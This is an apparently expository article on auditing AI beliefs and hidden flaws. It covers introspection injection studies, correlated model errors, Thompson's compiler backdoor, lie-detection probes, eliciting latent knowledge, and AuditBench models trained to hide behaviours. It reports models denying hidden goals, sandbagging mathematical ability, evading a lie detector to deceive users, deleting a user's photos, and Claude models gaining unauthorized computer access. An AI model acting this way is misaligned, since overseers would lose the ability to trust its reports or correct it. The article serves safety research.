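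It is hard to predict which prompt will work best. In Qwen, a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent worked best when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the helpful document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. Injection also shifted Qwen's answers by up to 26 percentage points on some factual questions that people often get wrong, so part of the effect may be a general increase in uncertainty.

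Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of the network that turn a disturbance into a report. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words in a prompt and asked the model which word it had affected, if any. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, the results were:

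| Model | Correct position | False alarms without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

These figures come from favorable conditions, because Zou and colleagues chose the strength, layer and concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports any change. A second group in a later layer, the router heads, helps determine which position it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the model tended to report no change even though the router heads still carried the location. A model can therefore have information about a disturbance without reporting it.

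In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) found a more extreme separation. He used an activation pattern that other researchers had identified by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The pattern is called the "pain direction" because of how they found it, and the name doesn't establish that a model suffers. Ferrara injected this pattern, or a related one, into three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked what had changed. As a control, he showed the model its altered answer without injecting the pattern and asked the same question.

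The two smaller models, one of them tested in two versions, gave almost no sign of noticing the injection. Ferrara tested 108 combinations of version, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials each. In 106 of them, the model never named the emotion with the injection unless it also named it from the text alone. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the injected pain in 2,880 trials. Leaving the injection on while the model answered made little difference.

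The state still affected what the models did. In one task, Qwen2.5-32B could delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in at least 80 percent of trials with the pain pattern and in at most 29 percent with the sadness pattern. Probes could distinguish the two patterns almost perfectly just before the model gave its report. After training on 80 tasks, the smaller models could report the states correctly on every new task. But when Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, the models often reported no state when given a new one. An agent might similarly learn to recognize the kinds of corruption it was trained on and miss others.

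### How much a detection proves

Critics question whether successful reports show that a model knows what is in its own mind. According to Ferrara, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models can detect that something unusual has happened more easily than they can identify it. If so, the project agent might notice that something had affected its estimate but be unable to restore it to 0.30.

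According to Zou and colleagues, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's "reality check" makes the broader objection that the results are consistent with general anomaly detection, and that evidence of introspection should include a separate process that represents the model's own state. Singh and colleagues also argue that a test must require access that only the model has, because a model can solve some tasks from clues in the input alone. Ely Hahami and colleagues raise the concern that an injection may make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything.

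The better experiments address some of these objections. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". Zou and colleagues kept the text fixed and asked for a position, so a tendency to say "yes" couldn't produce the right answer. Part of the dispute is about whether to call anomaly detection introspection. Zou and colleagues argue that it can be, if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through the model's written output, and is more than a direct translation of that change into words.

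Researchers also dispute how large this ability is. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard it is to find an injection. They disturbed one of nine sentences in a prompt for OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple probe to identify which one. Before the model had any training, when its weights were still random, the probe was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Early in training, the probe reached 98 percent while the model's own answers were still no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 90 percent of the time.

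A strong injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through almost any network of this kind, and the model only has to learn to detect it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed without broad access to its own computation. The result also depends on the details of the injection, since the finished model's accuracy fell to 38 percent when they disturbed a later layer. Whatever its philosophical status, anomaly detection would help an agent find corruption, but only if the corruption leaves a similar trace.

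### Why a disturbance may be easier to notice than a belief

Language models sometimes notice a concept that someone has just injected, but they rarely express doubt about a plausible fact planted by training. Injection leaves the model's weights unchanged, so one interpretation is that the model can still compare the disturbed state with its usual one. Finetuning changes the weights, including whatever the model would use to judge that something was out of place, so the planted belief may become part of what is normal for the model. If reward raised the project agent's estimate through thousands of small updates, the change would resemble finetuning more than injection.

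None of these experiments tests this interpretation directly, and they differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. They used different models, and an injection can be much larger and more abrupt than the effect of a planted fact. Lindsey asked whether the model had noticed a change, while Slocum and colleagues mostly asked whether a claim was true. Ferrara's results also show that an unusual state isn't always detected, since his models failed to report an injected state that strongly affected their behavior. Models may also detect a change without being able to identify what kind it is. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told Qwen that someone had finetuned its weights toward a concept, it detected injections about as well as when they described the method correctly.

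A fairer test would use the same model, the same fact and the same question. Researchers could finetune one copy of a model to plant a fact, measure the average difference between its activations and the original's, and add that difference to the original's activations. Slocum and colleagues have already measured such differences in a small model, and found that they contained information about the planted fact even on unrelated text. If the interpretation is right, the original should report a change more often than the finetuned copy does, even though their activations are similar.

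Another test would be to keep a concept injected while training a model further on ordinary text, so that the disturbance became its normal state. Researchers could ask the model at intervals whether it noticed anything unusual. Under this interpretation, the model would detect the concept less often as it adapted, and might eventually report a disturbance when researchers removed the injection. If it still detected the concept as often after long training as at first, the interpretation would probably be wrong.

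## Auditing an AI system's beliefs from outside

A belief audit is an outside examination of what a system believes and whether those beliefs are sound. The auditor, whether a person or another system, may find an error that a corrupted system can't find by examining itself. The audit helps only to the extent that the auditor doesn't make the same mistakes as the system.

Suppose two checkers each miss an error with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. The probability that both miss it is

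p² + r p(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that both checkers miss an error if their misses are independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, which is r times the variance p(1 − p). If each checker misses 10 percent of errors, both miss 1 percent when r is 0 and 8.2 percent when r is 0.8. The second checker therefore catches 90 percent of the errors that the first one misses when r is 0, but only 18 percent when r is 0.8.

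Correlated checkers can also seem more thorough than they are. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and auditors can estimate the number of errors in the same way. Suppose a system has 1,000 errors and two independent checkers find 900 each, with 810 in common. The estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810, or 1,000. The checkers have found 990 between them, so they correctly conclude that ten remain. If the correlation r between the checkers is 0.8 and each still finds 900, they have 882 in common, and the estimated total falls to about 918. They have found 918 between them, so they would conclude that no errors remain when there are 82.

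### A compiler that hides its own corruption

A case from computer security shows how a second, different checker can expose corruption that careful inspection misses. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. The C compiler is itself written in the C programming language. Thompson (1984) described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how he had corrupted it.

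Thompson changed the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it made that program accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognize its own source code and insert both changes into the new version. After compiling this once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every later compiler built from the clean source would still contain them, because the compiler executable used to build it would put them back.

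A harmless example in the same lecture shows how an executable can store a fact that its source code doesn't contain. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's code number, 11, in the source and compiles it. The programmer can then rewrite the source to define the symbol in terms of itself, so that only the executable still contains the number.

A common test of compilers repeatedly builds the compiler with its own previous version and checks that the last two versions are identical. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) explains that this test finds many accidental errors but that a corrupted compiler can pass it, because the test only checks self-consistency and a compiler with Thompson's changes reproduces them in each new version.

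Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, adds a second compiler that someone wrote separately. In the simplest case, the compiler under test comes from an earlier copy with the same source code, and the test has three steps:

1. Compile the source code with the second compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the executable under test.

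Different compilers normally produce different executables from the same source code, so the result of step 1 won't match the executable under test. But if both compilers work correctly, the two executables should behave the same way, so they should produce identical outputs when they compile the same source code. This requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a large industrial one and a small one that contained malicious code.

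The second compiler can be slow or limited, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. The defender can choose it after the attack, so an attacker would have had to corrupt every compiler the defender might use. Passing the test shows only that the executable matches its source code, which people still have to read. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a Microsoft compiler that quietly added code for collecting usage data to other people's programs. Wheeler's method wouldn't normally detect that.

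A trained AI system has no source code that specifies what it should believe, so an auditor can't make this kind of exact comparison. The auditor can compare the system's answers or behavior with another system's, but the two may share errors.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

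Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. An auditor who replaces a weak checker with a stronger one may therefore miss fewer errors but have a less independent checker.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if the errors are independent. Some of the correlation may come from events that nobody could have predicted, which push every forecaster's error in the same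 direction.

Small models also share errors when they estimate unfamiliar quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that give less weight to extreme cases. In one comparison of fifteen models, combining them did not reduce their bias, although independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9. Errors in the answer key explained little of this shared error.

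Shared errors matter most when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it rejected correct answers that it didn't know. If the project agent asked another model with the same optimistic bias to grade its forecasts, the grades would be high but provide little information about the projects.

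### Questions with known answers

The most direct audit uses questions whose answers the auditor already knows. The auditor asks each question twice, once when the system has something to gain from a particular answer and once when it doesn't. The answers can then be compared with the truth and with each other:

| With nothing at stake | With a reward at stake | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
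| Right | Right | No sign of corruption on this question |
| Right | Wrong | The reward affects what the system says, and possibly what it believes |
| Wrong | Wrong | Ignorance, or a distortion that training has made permanent |

For the project agent, the auditor could use a hundred finished projects whose results the agent hasn't seen. The agent would estimate their chances twice, once when its budget depended on the answer and once when nothing did. If it said 0.76 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, it would still be able to produce the accurate estimate. If it said 0.76 both times, the auditor would need the actual results to find the error.

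Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a comparison of this kind to establish what models believed. They kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they counted that answer as one it believed to be false. This assumes that the hint changed only what the model said. But a hint can also work as evidence, as users' opinions do in studies of sycophancy, so it might change the model's belief too.

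An outside audit has to cover the right subjects, since a system can be accurate about chemistry and still overrate its own projects. A system that recognizes a test may also answer more carefully than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

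### Comparison with an earlier version

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. An auditor can put the same questions to a checkpoint from before the reward training and to the finished model, then compare the answers. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, so this method can cover many more questions than a test that depends on them.

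Most changes will probably be harmless, because training also teaches models things that are true. The auditor can narrow the search by checking whether the changes depend on what the system stood to gain. For example, the tilting formula would raise an estimated chance of success from 0.30 to 0.76 for the agent's own project, but lower it from 0.30 to 0.05 for a rival's project that the agent wanted to fail as much as it wanted its own to succeed. Ordinary learning should usually produce changes largely unrelated to the agent's interests, so a consistent relationship between the two would point to corruption, even before any project had finished.

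Comparing an altered model with the original can also reveal damage that the altered model would have trouble noticing. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs in models by training them on synthetic documents about companies and products that don't exist, then tested what else had changed. The original Qwen3-14B gave a 3 percent chance that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, was real, while a version trained on these documents gave 53 percent. For Harry Potter, the figure rose from 1 to 55 percent. Neither change was related to the beliefs the researchers meant to plant.

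Nutter and colleagues reduced this damage by a method they call grafting. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to follow instructions. Let θ_base be the weights after the first stage and θ_post the weights after the second. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the synthetic documents, recorded the change in its weights, Δ, and added this to the finished model:

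θ_post + Δ.

The grafted version of Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation an 18 percent chance of being real, but it accepted the invented companies and products in the documents as firmly as the directly trained version did. Grafting also worked on a 284-billion-parameter model, though it prevented a smaller share of the damage.

This research was meant to install beliefs, but it also applies to auditing. A model with a planted belief may show few signs of damage elsewhere, so normal answers about fictional companies don't show that the rest of its beliefs are sound. An auditor has to ask about the planted belief itself or about things that depend on it.

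A checkpoint can reveal only errors that arose after developers saved it. If the original text was already too optimistic about business projects, both the base model and the finished one will be too. A model that another company trained separately may avoid some of these errors, but the correlations Kim and colleagues measured show that it will share many others.

### Reading beliefs from activations

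An auditor with access to a model's internals can try to read its beliefs without relying on its answers. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on the activations a model produced while processing statements that people had labeled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find truth without labels by looking for a pattern in the activations that gave each statement and its negation probabilities that added up to one and were not both near one half. Properties other than truth can also pass this coherence check, such as whether most people would agree with a statement.

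The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both approaches and found that the probes often failed on simple variations, such as statements with "not" added. They argued that high accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found a belief, because the probe may have found something that merely accompanied truth in its training statements. They also rejected the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs, since keeping track of what is true might help it predict.

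In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief. It should be accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, and similar across topics, and the model should use it. If an auditor finds a pattern in the project agent's activations that corresponds to 0.30, they could test whether the agent uses it by altering the pattern and seeing whether the agent funds different projects. If the agent's choices don't change, the pattern may only be a trace of the original records.

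Later probes are much more capable. Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that a competent model should know is false. Most of the transcripts can be labeled from the text alone. For example, a transcript may show a correct or incorrect answer, followed by the question "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The team trained probes to classify the replies from activations at several layers, then tested the probes on models doing quite different things.

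In one set of tests, models worked on ordinary computer tasks, sometimes with a hidden task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, the researchers made the model say whether it had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and used the probes to assess the answer. The best probe ranked a step toward a hidden task above an innocent step 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for the best monitor that read only the model's actions. The difference was larger when the researchers allowed only 1 percent of innocent steps to raise an alarm. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps toward hidden tasks than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model.

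Other tests used falsehoods that no one could identify from the text alone. Open models developed in China often repeat official positions on sensitive political questions, and a monitor that does the same would not flag them. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore labeled the answers with Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not share the censorship. In all but the smallest model, probes separated the most deceptive answers from fully truthful ones at least 98 percent of the time. The models' activations contained evidence that a similar model reading their answers would probably have missed.

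The researchers also tested eight models that had acquired hidden goals through other training. Each model denied having a goal that it did have and, separately, one that it didn't. For five of the models, the probes ranked the false denials above the honest ones between 90.4 and 99.7 percent of the time. The researchers also asked the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. With this method, the median across the eight models was 91.3 percent, compared with 90.8 percent for the probes. An auditor might therefore get much of the probes' benefit by reading the probabilities of a model's possible answers instead of only the answer it chooses.

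One of the eight models steered business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied it when asked, but behaved normally with customers on the free plan. Probes caught 94 percent of its false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of its denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs when it is playing its role for free customers. They give a similar explanation for a model that hid its mathematical ability. The probes barely distinguished that model's denials from honest ones (63 percent), but detection rose to 93 percent once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior.

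These explanations may be right, but they make the probes harder to evaluate. If an auditor treats every failure of a probe as proof that the model believed what it said, no result can count against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked the mathematics case against a second method for interpreting activations, which is better than relying on the probe alone.

Such a probe could show whether the project agent still holds a lower estimate while it reports 0.76. If it does, the probe might raise an alarm. But if reward has changed the estimate itself, the agent believes what it reports, and the probe has nothing to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can be only as accurate as the model's own belief. Some planted facts also leave no difference in activations that probes can find.

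### Eliciting latent knowledge

An auditor could also train a model to report what it knows. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a problem with this approach, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts the results of each possible action, including what the cameras will show, using far more knowledge than any person has.

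The owner adds a component called the reporter, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer, hoping it will learn to translate the system's knowledge into words. It could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the camera pictures. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever people judge correctly.

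A thief might replace the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the system predicted this, a reporter that translates the system's knowledge would answer that the diamond is gone, whereas one that predicts human judgments would answer that it is safe.

More training of the same kind won't necessarily favor the translator, and mistakes in the labels can favor the other reporter. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong. Training penalizes a perfect translator in those 100 cases because it disagrees with the labels, but never penalizes a reporter that perfectly predicts what people would conclude. Training could still produce the translator if that were easier to learn, but Christiano and colleagues found no method that would guarantee this in the worst case.

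The project agent's reporter might learn to predict what the owner would conclude from attractive progress reports. It could then answer that a project will succeed even if the agent gives the project a 0.30 chance. The owner would take this answer as the agent's own estimate, although the reporter would only be repeating a judgment the owner could have made alone.

The results from FIBS give some reason for optimism. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on cases that a person could label from the transcript, and the probes still worked on cases that couldn't be labeled from the transcript alone. But someone had to know the truth to score those tests. A probe that works on hidden goals and political falsehoods might still fail on questions that nobody can answer.

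### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by giving auditors a model with a deliberately planted flaw. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score language models, and to conceal this aim. Four teams tried to find the flaw without being told what it was. The three that succeeded had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model.

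One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They planted each behavior by training on either example conversations or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess.

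An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of an investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the tools used a second model to generate a wide range of prompts:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
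| Having the model write the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Reading reports from Petri, an automated auditing system | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

More access didn't always help. When the researchers adjusted the activations toward honesty, models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. Other tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator misinterpreted. For example, after reading reports that a model became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, it wrongly concluded that the model was sycophantic.

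The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents. The rate fell to 22.2 percent with the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had been directly penalized for confessing. With this group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary conversation alone.

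One planted behavior resembles the project agent's bias. Models with it gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation because it had no reason to vary who was asking. When it had the model write messages as a user, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

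These results are hard to apply directly to false beliefs that arise from ordinary reward training. The planted flaws were mostly habits of behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such narrow training leaves concentrated traces in a model. A bias that built up gradually over long training might be more spread out and harder to find. Real auditors also don't know how many flaws a model has, and a list of ten guesses with one right answer would leave them nine wrong guesses to investigate.

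### Feedback that doesn't come from the state it describes

Auditors can examine a system only occasionally, but a training process can apply the same principle of independence continuously. In 2017, Tom Everitt and colleagues studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states, or situations the agent can be in. An agent normally learns a state's reward by entering it. If the state corrupts the signal, as the delusion box does, the signal can show the highest possible reward whatever the state's real value.

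Everitt and colleagues proved that no agent can reliably do well in this setting without further assumptions. For any world the agent might be in, there is another in which it makes the same observations but the good and bad states are swapped. Whatever the agent does will turn out badly in at least one of the two.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, someone could describe the delusion box to the agent and explain why it is worthless before the agent enters it, when the box can't affect the message. If at most q states give corrupt information and at least 2q + 1 states provide information about each state, the majority will always be right. If two states are corrupt, for instance, five states providing information about each state are enough.

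The project agent could get reports on whether a project had succeeded from the bank, the customers and two outside inspectors, as well as from the people running it. If each of these five sources had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. But if there were an 8 percent chance that a single cause, such as a false set of accounts, would mislead all five, a majority would be wrong at least 8 percent of the time. A correct majority is guaranteed only if there is a reliable limit on the number of corrupt sources, and a shared cause can corrupt more sources than that limit allows.

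The method also has to keep the agent from influencing its sources. If the agent's reward depended on the inspectors' reports, it might gain more by impressing the inspectors than by choosing better projects. A language model that grades its own summaries doesn't meet this requirement, because the model being evaluated also produces the grade.

### Training against the audit

A developer who finds a fault will want to train the model until it passes the audit. This may remove the fault, or only the signs that the audit detects. Suppose an audit catches a corrupted model 90 percent of the time, and the developer changes the model slightly after each failure. If each new version is equally corrupt and has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the developer has a 65 percent chance of getting a corrupted model that passes within ten attempts. The audit is reliable when used once, but using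 it repeatedly in this way selects for corruption that it can't detect.

Training a model directly on an audit's result can produce the same effect faster. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. Under one common training method, some models learned to evade the detector and deceived users more than 85 percent of the time. With a sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, the same method produced honest models. Training against an audit therefore doesn't always spoil it, but the developer needs some other test to tell whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade the audit.

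Sutradhar and Roger had this problem after they rewarded a model for not citing its prompt. They also tested it with other kinds of questions and examined its activations, neither of which the reward had covered, but they still concluded that the training had made their main test harder to trust.

Developers can protect an audit by keeping some of its questions and methods out of training and using them rarely. Defenders who use Wheeler's method have a similar advantage, because they can choose their second compiler after the attacker has finished. An auditor of the project agent could wait until training was complete to choose which past projects to ask about.

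### Checking the auditor

An auditor may have its own biases and incentives, but checking it doesn't require an endless chain of more trustworthy auditors. Testers can plant flaws in a system and measure how often the auditor misses them. A second auditor with different weaknesses can also catch errors that the first one overlooks, even if it is less capable overall.

Preparing for outside review can reveal what an internal search has missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. An AI agent helped with the search, which found three cases. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic came across a set that the search had left out, which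 contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that seemed most relevant, and found no others as serious. This result calls for some caution, because a Claude model might overlook the same things as the models it was reviewing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's own review of the company's risk assessment. The review can identify weak arguments, but its independence is limited because the assessment concerns Claude models. If training had given those models a mistaken view of their own safety, the reviewer might share it.

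METR published an outside review of part of that report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not independently check its evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or stop publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments.

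A later project gave METR more access, but the public could see less of what it had found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers make faster progress. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of what it showed.
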